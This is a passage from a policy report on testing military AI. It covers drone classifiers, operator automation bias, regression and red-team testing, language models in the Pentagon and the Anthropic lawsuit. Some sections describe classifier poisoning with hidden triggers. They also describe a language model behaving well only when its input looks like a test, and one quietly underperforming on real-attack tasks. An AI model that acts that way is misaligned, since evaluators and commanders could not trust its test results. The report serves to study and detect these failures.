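Realistic false alerts are also slow to collect. At 1 false alert per 1,000 lorries and 2,000 lorries per patrol, an analyst would see two per patrol, so collecting 300 would take 150 patrols. Testers can save time by adding false alerts, but this changes what they are measuring, because an analyst who finds that every other alert is wrong will look much harder than one who has seen nothing wrong all week. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors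 with aids that are consistently accurate. So if the developer improves the classifier, the analysts may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, which would make the old figure for c out of date.

People also differ from one another. Suppose that one analyst in five approves nearly everything. A trial with three analysts has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of including none of them, however many alerts each analyst sees. With 20 analysts the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

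Simulated operators would solve the shortage of people for testing if they behaved like real operators. Helmer considered such models highly desirable but said that nobody can yet build them "in any validated manner". Testers would have to validate a model by comparing it with real people in the same conditions, so they would still need the people they lack. A model that matched rested analysts in an exercise might not match tired analysts under fire, or analysts whose commander had just told them to trust the machine.

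Testers can find some problems without many participants. In system-theoretic process analysis, engineers draw a diagram of who controls what, including the people, and ask how harm could result if somebody gave each command at the wrong time, for too long, or not at all. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes a team that did this before flying an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the required safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between human and machine, and made 49 changes to its flight-test procedures. An analysis like this might have caught the Patriot "ready" order. This method can identify mistakes an operator could make, but not how often operators will make them.

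### What testers measure

The guidebook says the Pentagon's measures for human-machine teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Those in use or under discussion include the following.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Operators' own ratings, or eye tracking | A relaxed analyst may be approving everything |
| Reliance | Shares of wrong alerts approved and correct alerts rejected | Targets for which the machine gave no alert |
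| Time to intervene | Seconds from the first sign of trouble to the operator's command | An average hides the slowest responses |
| Awareness of the situation | Questions about what is happening and what will happen next | The questions may themselves make operators pay attention |

The right measures depend on the operator's role. For systems that need a person's approval, the guidebook tells testers to focus on whether the display lets that person make an informed decision. For systems that a person only supervises, they should examine whether the machine detects anomalies and raises an alarm, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. Suppose a supervisor has 12 seconds to call off an attack and takes 8 on average. If one response in ten takes 15 seconds, one mistaken attack in ten will still go ahead.

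The guidebook warns that its methods assume people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress. It also excludes decision aids that take no physical action, so it seems not to cover the unarmed drone's classifier, which only alerts an analyst. Yet automation bias is a major risk for this kind of system.

### Evidence of human judgement

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase. American diplomats have given an example of too little judgment, stating that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve strikes "would be exercising little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

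Testers can detect reflexive approval if they know which alerts are false. An analyst who approves 98 per cent of correct alerts and 97 per cent of false ones is adding almost nothing, while one who approves 95 per cent of correct alerts and 10 per cent of false ones is clearly telling them apart. A high approval rate alone could come from a careless analyst or from a careful one with an excellent classifier. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue. One of them confirmed several restarts this way and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

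Besides catching false alerts, the operator must know what each command will do, as the F-18 case shows, and must have some information that does not come from the machine. Testers can check both requirements by questioning operators and cutting off sources of information one at a time. Hawley found that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls satisfied the older requirement for "positive human control."

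Some judgements have no correct answer that all reasonable officers would agree on. For example, an analyst may have to decide whether destroying a tank justifies the danger to people in a nearby house. Testers could still show analysts pairs of scenes that differ in one important fact, such as whether the house is occupied. If the analysts' decisions and reasons never change between paired scenes, they are probably not considering that fact.

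The American position also allows people to exercise judgement in advance, by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then acts by itself. The commander is then the person to test. Before an exercise, testers could ask commanders to predict what the weapon will attack and what it will leave alone, and then compare the predictions with what happens. A commander who can't predict what the weapon will do is in a poor position to judge whether to use it.

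None of these tests can determine how much judgement is "appropriate". Officials could turn the phrase into a requirement, for example that analysts reject at least nine in ten false alerts within ten seconds during the last hour of an eight-hour shift. Testers could check whether analysts meet it, but someone with the authority to accept deaths from the remaining false alerts would have to set the nine-in-ten threshold.

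## Does the evidence hold after updates, new conditions and enemy action?

Even if the armed drone and its analysts have passed every trial, the results cover only one version of the classifier, tested on particular roads, in particular weather, and against an opposing force directed by the testers. By the time an approving official reads the report, the developer may have retrained the classifier, the army may want to fly the drone somewhere else, and the enemy may have worked out what the drone looks for.

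### Updates

Developers usually fix a known fault by retraining, but a classifier that improves in snow may get worse in the desert, and an average score can hide this. Suppose the old version labels 920 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the new one 940. Retraining may have corrected 20 errors and added none, or corrected 60 and added 40. If the 40 new errors are all on lorries in the desert, the new version is worse for a force deployed there, despite its higher score.

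Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything has stopped working. The National Academies committee considered it necessary whenever someone retrains a model for use in the field. For a retrained network, testers have to cover everything the army relies on, including conditions the developer did not mean to affect and every fault found in earlier versions. They also need to compare the old and new versions picture by picture.

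Software that runs on stored images can be tested quickly. If the test uses 300 lorry pictures for each of 12 combinations of terrain and weather, a result with no errors puts the error rate below about 1 per cent in every combination. At ten pictures a second, the test takes six minutes.

Cheap tests are easy to abuse, though. Suppose a version that is not good enough has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 such versions and testers use fresh pictures each time, the chance that at least one gets through is

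1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If testers reuse the same pictures for each version, the developer gradually learns from the scores what the test contains. Testers therefore have to keep adding new pictures and report how many versions failed before one passed.

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires renewed testing or review in several situations. These apply as follows to the hunting drone, which chooses its own targets.

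| Change | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Any change after initial operational testing | Appropriate tests, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded |
| A new operating state, such as following a moving vehicle | Additional tests of how the drone behaves in that state |
| New rules for moving between states | Possibly more operational testing of the whole weapon |
| Algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures that differ substantially from those approved | Senior review before development and again before fielding |

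The middle two rows suit hand-written software better than neural networks. Retraining the drone's classifier doesn't change its operating states (searching, tracking, attacking), but may change which vehicles the drone attacks. The drone's owners would have to rely on the first row, which leaves officials to decide what testing is "appropriate".

"Substantially" is also vague, and fifty small retrainings could add up to a very different classifier. The directive at least sets the approved weapon, rather than the previous version, as the baseline for comparison. To apply that rule, someone has to keep a copy of the approved version and test each new one against it.

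All of this assumes that the model does not change between releases, which is true of most current models, according to the National Academies committee. A model that learns in the field changes without a release, so nothing triggers a new test. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems warns that such a model may "drift" away from the performance its users need, or lose nearly all of its original training, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Performance in rare situations is most at risk. A drone that learns from a summer of clear roads may get worse at recognising vehicles in snow, and its operators would not notice until winter.

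According to the guidebook, learning also has an advantage, since an enemy can predict a system that never changes. A reasonable compromise would be to let a copy of the classifier learn on the ground and install it on the drone only after it passes the regression tests. The drone would adapt more slowly, but its commander would always know which version was flying.

### New conditions

Forces often use weapons in ways that nobody tested at first. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they developed techniques for using the same bomb. An autonomous weapon has no crew to work out new techniques in flight, so testers will probably have to do more to prove that a new use works. The guidebook also describes a hypothetical surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite, which commanders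 later want to fly where an enemy is jamming the signals.

Moving a program from a simulator to an aircraft also changes its operating conditions. DARPA's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report on military testing, said that when DARPA moved the program into a real aircraft, the novel behaviour that had excited its developers often made the safety pilots switch it off (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*). DARPA's statement that safety pilots never had to intervene covered only the later dogfights against a crewed F-16.

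Once the drone is in service, nobody labels its pictures, so the army can't simply count its mistakes. It can still check whether the pictures have changed. Suppose that in trials the drone's detector of unfamiliar inputs rejected 5 per cent of vehicles. At 400 vehicles a day, that is 20 rejections on average, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

If vehicles are rejected independently of one another, a day with more than 33 rejections (three standard deviations above the average) would be very unusual. The army could set an alarm at that level and look for a cause when it goes off.

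Such an alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the classifier is making more mistakes. The number of alerts is just as ambiguous. On the border road from earlier, with 10 armoured vehicles and 2,000 lorries, the drone raised about 29 alerts, 20 of them false. If it now raises 49, the false-alert rate may have doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, which would be a reason to ground the drone. Or there may now be 32 armoured vehicles on the road, which could be the start of an attack.

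Some changes don't show in the pictures. If an allied unit starts driving captured enemy tanks, the tanks look the same as before, but attacking them is now a mistake. Only information from outside the drone, such as a report from the allied unit, can reveal the change.

The army therefore needs people to check a sample of the classifier's answers. They can easily check all 49 alerts, but finding the tanks it missed is much harder. If it missed 5 among nearly 2,000 vehicles that set off no alert, and analysts review 300 of those at random, they have only a 56 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would do better to concentrate on pictures that the detector rejected or that conflict with another sensor's data, although a sample chosen this way can't give an overall error rate.

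These checks require the drone to record each picture with its label and score, the version of the classifier, the place and weather, and what the analyst decided. The version matters because an old classifier's mistakes are weak evidence of how a new one will perform. Under the directive, the operational test office sets standards for collecting data after fielding.

### Enemy action

An enemy, unlike snow, tries to fool the classifier. Physical attacks change the scene in front of the camera with paint, nets, decoys or specially designed patterns. DARPA (2019) gives the well-known example of an altered stop sign that a person could still read easily but that a self-driving car's software took for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Digital attacks change the picture after the camera has taken it.

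An attacker can poison a classifier by planting misleading examples in its training data. The poisoned classifier may work normally until a particular marking appears in a picture, and then give the label the attacker wants. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the marking, so even 100,000 of them would not reveal the problem. Retraining on pictures from the battlefield increases this risk because the enemy controls part of what the drone films. Quick updates that help a force adapt to new conditions may therefore also give the enemy a chance to poison the classifier.

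Attackers can also target the system around the model. DARPA (2025) listed eight ways to attack a battlefield AI system, including tampering with its sensors, its databases and the links between them. A test team that checks only the classifier would miss most of these.

DARPA began its first large programme on the problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because existing defences worked only against attacks their designers had defined in advance. One product was Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test (DARPA, 2021). Researchers can therefore compare defences fairly, but a defence that survives every attack in the testbed may still fail against a new one. By March 2024 the agency had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief AI office. A DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that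 the defences were "state-of-the-art", which compares them with other defences but doesn't show how often they work.

Nobody seems to know how well these attacks would work in a war. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the web page for a later programme, researchers have mostly tested them in controlled conditions and have not demonstrated them in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI are "largely unknown". A pattern that fools a classifier in a laboratory may fail when it is muddy and seen from a drone 800 metres up. But an approving official has little reason to be reassured, because the lack of demonstrations doesn't show that the systems are secure.

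### Why an adaptive enemy spoils the statistics

A failure rate measured in trials, such as the share of tanks a classifier misses, holds only for the same mix of conditions, and an enemy can change that mix on purpose.

| How the tank is hidden | Share of trials | Tanks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Not hidden | 90 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Under a net | 9 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Under a net with snow on it | 1 per cent | 60 per cent |

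The average miss rate is

0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 60 ≈ 3.1 per cent

An enemy who discovers the weakness shown in the last row will put a net and snow over every tank, and the classifier will then miss 60 per cent of them, even though it has not changed and the testers made no error. Another 10,000 trials with the same mix would only have measured the 3.1 per cent more precisely.

The enemy also needs to find such a trick only once, because every drone with the same classifier has the same weakness. Human observers differ from one another, so one may notice what the others missed.

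Testers can respond in part by reporting the worst result as well as the average. They can also use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and can change its methods when one fails. DARPA is trying to build such a team for military AI through its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month programme of repeated exercises in battlefield-like settings.

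Under the plan, the red team will spend nine months on uncrewed ground vehicles and then repeat the work on drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Some design choices should make the results more useful. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that organisers will give the red team different amounts of information about the system, to measure how much an attacker gains from knowing more. The team must also consider effects on several sensors at once, because the drones carry both thermal and colour cameras and a painted pattern that deceives one type may not deceive the other.

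The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract in May 2026, so the work will probably continue into 2028. No results from the exercises seem to be public yet.

Officials should interpret a failed attack in testing cautiously. It shows that one team, with a certain amount of time, money and inside knowledge, did not find a weakness. The Pentagon guidebook acknowledges that adversarial testing depends on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong. A successful attack is much better evidence, because one is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

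The directive covers enemy action less clearly than it covers changes by the weapon's owner. It requires a new senior review when a "modified" version faces substantially different countermeasures. If the army changes nothing but the enemy starts using nets, it's unclear whether the drone counts as modified. The army would still have to monitor the change and decide whether to retest, but the senior officials might never hear of it.

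### Testing that continues after approval

For all three kinds of change, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends continuous testing, from early in development until the system leaves service. After a force accepts a system, testers would keep monitoring it, run regular exercises in difficult conditions and send red teams against it. The guidebook recommends this because complete testing before deployment is often impossible for such complex systems, and because many of the most serious failures are very rare.

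Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects wartime updates to come in "hours and days, not months and years". At the launch of the CNAS report, he said that AI without regular updates would become outdated and could become worse than having none. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, he proposes training people in combat units to test new versions themselves, instead of sending everything back to a central facility.

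Units could run a six-minute regression test, but a drone that passes 300 lorries a day needs about ten days to collect the 2,995 error-free passes that support an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Daily updates would restart the count each morning. Testing on the stored pictures would still catch old faults, but it can't show how the new version handles conditions that nobody has photographed. A unit that tests its own drone also has a strong incentive to pass it.

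One way to combine speed with control is to agree in advance on what may change without a new approval. The guidebook recommends documenting the acceptable risk and range of behaviour before deployment. For the armed drone, the limits might be these:

- The developer may retrain the classifier on new pictures but may not add a new kind of target.
- In every combination of terrain and weather, a new version must do at least as well on lorries as the approved one.
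- Each drone keeps the approved version, and its crew can restore it within an hour.
- If analysts find more than 3 false alerts per 1,000 lorries in a week, the drone flies unarmed until testers have explained why.

The last limit is probably the most valuable, because officials would choose the threshold before anyone knows which battle it will interrupt. It works only if units report incidents, including false alerts that an analyst caught in time. These near misses give testers the same information about the classifier as mistaken attacks, without anyone being killed.

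Continuous testing is expensive because it requires staff, equipment and data analysis for years after a normal programme would have finished testing. It can also disrupt operations. The logs need protection, because a record of what fools the drone would be very useful to the enemy. Engineers can save some effort by isolating critical software from the rest, so that a change to the map display needs only a short test. This does little to reduce testing of the classifier, which is critical software because it decides what counts as a target.

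The purchasing rules may not help either. According to the guidebook, contracts can be a problem and current policy "does not always support" continuous testing. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme through the documents that govern the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on when to retrain a model and how to manage declining performance, though supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps. Because they studied only documents, individual programmes may do more than the rules require, but a programme manager under pressure to save money could cut this work without breaking a clear rule.

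The more serious objection is that continuous testing may lead the military to discover faults on the battlefield instead of the test range. Shanahan himself warned that if fear of losing to China drives the Pentagon to field AI as fast as possible, it will discover in combat that systems don't work as intended. A week after President Trump ordered the rapid update of Directive 3000.09, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the department would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing or sped up fielding.

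The guidebook is right that some faults will appear only in use. That is a reason to test after approval as well as before it, but an impatient official could easily treat it as permission to test less beforehand. The harm from testing less would depend on how much damage a mistake does and whether anyone notices it. A false alert from the unarmed drone takes up a few seconds of an analyst's time, and the analyst can record the error. The hunting drone would respond to the same mistake by attacking a lorry, possibly far behind enemy lines where nobody can inspect the wreck. If the army confirms only one in five of the drone's mistaken attacks and suspends it after three confirmed cases, it will have made 15 mistaken attacks on average by then.

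## Can general-purpose models be verified for military use?

Testers may not find every way the drone's classifier can fail, but because it has only one task, they know that a failure is either a false alert or a missed tank. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, has no single task. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of text, and its users adapt it to whatever they need, which in the American forces now ranges from travel forms to lists of targets.

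### Language models in the American forces

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models. By the following September, 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform and about 500,000 did so nearly every day, an official said in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when President Trump's second term began. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gives a higher figure from another official, so the two officials may be counting users differently. By April, staff had also built 100,000 agents on the platform. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself, using other software.

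Google's Gemini was the first model on the Pentagon's generative AI portal, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes ChatGPT's role as unclassified paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Pentagon officials have boasted of using the portal to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). If such a report covered a weapon's test results, a mistake by the model could mislead the committees that are supposed to oversee the weapon.

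Other uses are much closer to combat. The Maven Smart System, in which Claude helped to rank targets during the Iran campaign, had more than 100,000 users by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a further step towards automation.

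ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil after "months of security testing" (Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). All three models have cleared Impact Level 5, which permits a system to store and process sensitive unclassified data. This clearance is useful evidence that the data are safe from outsiders, but it doesn't measure how often a model's answers are wrong.

### What is new for testers

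Suppose the commander at the border gets an assistant built on a language model. It reads patrol reports, intercepted radio messages and the drone's alerts, and officers can ask it anything, including which vehicles to attack first.

The model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If the assistant names the wrong vehicle in 5 per cent of runs, a tester who asks once has a 95 per cent chance of missing the mistake. The tester would have to ask 59 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Engineers can make the software always choose the most probable token, which makes the answers more repeatable but not more accurate.

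Nobody has written a specification that covers everything an officer might ask a general-purpose model. Many questions also have several acceptable answers, so testers can't simply compare the output with an answer key. Burden and colleagues explain that testers instead use a rubric, which a person or another AI applies to each answer. Any marking mistakes that person or AI makes then affect the test result.

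The formula for error-free trials requires testers to draw trials from the same mix of cases that the system will meet in use. Testers could at least count the lorries on the road for the drone, but for the assistant they would have to predict what officers will ask next month, and officers will change their questions as they learn what it can do.

Suppliers rarely disclose all their training data, so testers may not know whether the model has already seen the test. Suppose 40 per cent of the questions were in the training data and the model gets all of those right, but only 70 per cent of the others. Its score is

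0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82 per cent

An official would expect the model to score 82 per cent on new questions, but it would score 70. Testers can avoid this error by writing their own questions and keeping them secret, but they will have to write more each time the supplier replaces the model and they need to test again.

### The "safety co-option" argument

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the research organisation AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that the commercial evaluations of general-purpose models fall well short of defence standards for verification and validation.

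Khlaaf and West begin by asking who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, thought that in a democracy experts should calculate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year. Khlaaf and West object that no public body has agreed on a limit for military AI, so the companies that build the models choose both the standard and the test.

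Engineers in other fields often express such limits as safety integrity levels. The last column below shows the results of applying the formula for error-free trials to the levels Khlaaf and West give.

| Level | Highest permitted chance of failure each time the system is needed | Error-free trials needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 29 |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
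| 4 | 0.01 per cent | About 30,000 |

A test team could run any of these on stored documents, but first somebody has to decide which level the border assistant needs.

Khlaaf and West then criticise the tests themselves. They argue that a high score on general puzzles is poor evidence that a model can help to find targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular design against particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general. AI companies also use some engineering terms loosely. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the word for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, and then adjusting its safeguards. A traditional safety case covers one use in one setting, but companies have written about safety cases for claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe",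 without defining the catastrophe or saying how small its probability must be. An official deciding whether to approve a system may see these terms and assume that the traditional engineering checks have been done.

Their main military example is Israel's use of such models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that the models are less accurate in Arabic. They warn that errors build up when the output of one system becomes the input of the next. If transcription, translation, working out a location and matching it to a target were each right 95 per cent of the time, and failed independently, the whole chain would be right only

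0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent

of the time.

The central point is correct whatever the companies' motives, but some of the supporting claims are weaker. Khlaaf and West write that neural networks cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data. That is too strong for today's models, which often handle unfamiliar problems well, though testers have difficulty predicting when they won't. Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as a standard because machines and people fail in different ways. But a commander who must choose between the assistant and an exhausted staff officer has good reason to ask which makes fewer serious mistakes, even if the one chosen must still meet a fixed limit.

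### Testing one use at a time

The best answer to Khlaaf and West is to accept their premise that testers need a specific use, and to provide one. The army can restrict the model to a specific job, test it on that job, and have people and ordinary software check its work.

For example, the army might limit the border assistant to extracting the time, place and type of vehicle from each patrol report and copying the sentence it relied on. This is a specification, so officers can mark 3,000 old reports by hand and compare their answers with the assistant's. A short program, which engineers can verify by the usual methods, can check that the copied sentence appears in the report and discard the answer if it doesn't. The duty officer then sees the sentence next to the answer.

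Suppose that in 1,000 reports the assistant invents a sentence 10 times, misreads a real one 5 times and overlooks a vehicle 5 times. The program catches all 10 inventions. The officer, who sees the sentence on the screen, might catch 4 of the 5 misreadings. Neither would catch the 5 omissions, because an omission leaves nothing on the screen to check. In that case, 6 of the 20 errors would get through. To catch some of the omissions, somebody would have to keep reading a share of the reports in full.

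This method gives up much of what makes a general-purpose model attractive. It would also be very expensive to apply everywhere, since giving each of the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil the 299 error-free trials for level 2 would take about 30 million trials. Many of these agents probably do clerical work in which mistakes cause little harm, so the Pentagon could reserve such testing for the ones that influence the use of force.

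Keeping the uses apart may be the hardest part. An officer who has a general chat window can paste in a patrol report and ask what to attack, even if the model isn't approved for that use, so the limit has to be built into the software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department must be more deliberate about making sure its models are "fit for purpose". He cited the shortage and cost of computing power, but smaller models for narrower jobs would probably also be easier to test.

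### Published evaluations

The Pentagon's manual on operational testing leaves out generative AI, so test teams have had to rely on other guidance. The department created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. Khlaaf and West criticize the task force for studying general capabilities instead of using established safety methods. They also say its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, has published few details of how it will conduct tests. In December 2024, the Chief AI office released a generative AI version of its responsible AI toolkit to help project teams identify and manage the risks of a proposed use. Teams can use such a toolkit to plan tests, but someone must still decide which results are acceptable.

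In January 2025 the Chief AI office announced the results of a trial in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The design had merit because the testers were likely users and the tasks were defined. But a failure rate can't be calculated from the results without the number of attempts and a check on which findings were real.

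*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, alliances and international cooperation. Three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven treated countries differently to some degree, and often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The models are now out of date and the scenarios have no agreed right answers, so the rankings are of little use to a buyer. The study is still good evidence that a force that replaces one supplier's model with another's may get different advice about the same crisis.

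The clearest public description of how the Pentagon tests a model comes from a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Before any new version of Anthropic's Claude goes into operation, the department and outside cloud companies test its security and give it prompts that imitate real uses. They compare its answers with those of a baseline and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation. This testing is closer to validation than the practices Khlaaf and West criticise, but the scores and pass marks do not seem to be public.

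### Behaviour in tests and in use

The drone's classifier does the same calculation on a picture whether the picture was taken at a test range or at the border. A language model's input usually includes some description of the situation, and the model's behaviour can change with that description.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that models such as Claude can respond in ways their developers did not intend, and that the risk is greater when they act with little human supervision. Suppose a model is told in a security exercise that every target is simulated, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. If it gives those instructions more weight than signs that its surroundings are real, it could break into a real company's computers. A model could also behave well only because its input looks like a test. Both possibilities make good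 behaviour in an exercise weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a war than it would be for a classifier.

A model could also perform worse when the same task is described differently. Suppose the border assistant gets 90 per cent of planning tasks right when the input describes an exercise, but only 84 per cent when it describes a real attack. Trials that used only exercises would not reveal the difference.

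If the assistant openly refuses to help with the attack, the staff officer can do the work another way, but if it does a worse job without saying so, the officer gets a worse plan that looks finished.

Testers can check whether a model performs differently when a task's description changes by presenting the same task in several ways, such as an exercise, a real operation and a civilian problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between scores of 90 and 84 per cent, they would need about 490 independent items under each description. They could also insert tasks with known answers into ordinary work, where the input looks the same as usual. Neither method would reveal a problem that appears only under a description nobody thought to try.

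### Who controls a model after testing?

An official who approves a model also needs to know who can change it afterwards and who can limit its use. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over both questions in court in 2026.

Anthropic supplied Claude on terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy required suppliers to permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two bans. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A court in California struck down one designation on August 27. On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

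The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war, that its performance could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that it was a "black box" which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority found it "deeply sobering" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the department can't go on using models "trapped in amber". The majority also held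 that the law covers such influence even if the supplier's intentions are good. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a policy group that sided with the government, argues that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the armed forces.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's limits on Claude's use came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The California court found it undisputed that a deployed model does not change, and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The two limits existed only in the contract. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, and did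 not mean it to punish a company for openly enforcing its terms. She warned that the next supplier would face the same threat.

The two courts were partly describing different periods. The model stays fixed between releases, so the Pentagon's test results remain valid for that version, as the California court's findings imply. Over several releases the appeals court has a point, because the supplier's training choices can change how the model behaves and no military will use an old version forever. Repeating the tests should reveal most sizable accidental changes, but is much less likely to reveal a deliberately hidden one, for the same reason that ordinary test images fail to show that a classifier has been poisoned.

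The government conceded in California that Claude is inherently no riskier than any other black-box model. If the Pentagon's tests can't detect a hidden change in Claude, they can't be expected to detect one in Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok. The Pentagon would then be relying on trust in its suppliers instead of the evidence it is supposed to have.

The parties also disagreed about who should set limits on use. A supplier that says its product is unreliable for some purpose gives useful evidence, much as an aircraft manufacturer does when it publishes a maximum speed. A ban goes further, because it also settles how much risk is acceptable. Under Starr's principle, which Khlaaf and West defend, a company should not make that decision. It is not clear that a defense secretary drafting a contract should make it either, if elected representatives have never debated the question. Testing could at least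 narrow the dispute. Anthropic could show the department the results that led it to call Claude unreliable, and the department could run its own trials and publish a limit it is prepared to defend.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. In March, the Pentagon had ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. When a unit replaces Claude with another company's model, its testers have to start again, because the test results for Claude are not evidence about the replacement.

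## Can the overseers obtain, judge and act on the evidence?

When a Pentagon unit replaces Claude with another model, someone outside the unit needs to check that its testers tested the new model from scratch. The same kind of check is needed when a developer retrains a classifier or an army moves a drone from desert to snow. Even with better tests, overseers need to receive the results, understand them, and have the power to refuse a system that did badly.

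In the United States, the operational test office is the body best placed to obtain, judge and act on evidence about weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). In 1986 Congress also put the office in charge of live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it protects its crew. It did so after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

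### The cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, Military Times reported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the effects in the first half of 2026. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), shows that the office had partly recovered by January 2026.

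| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
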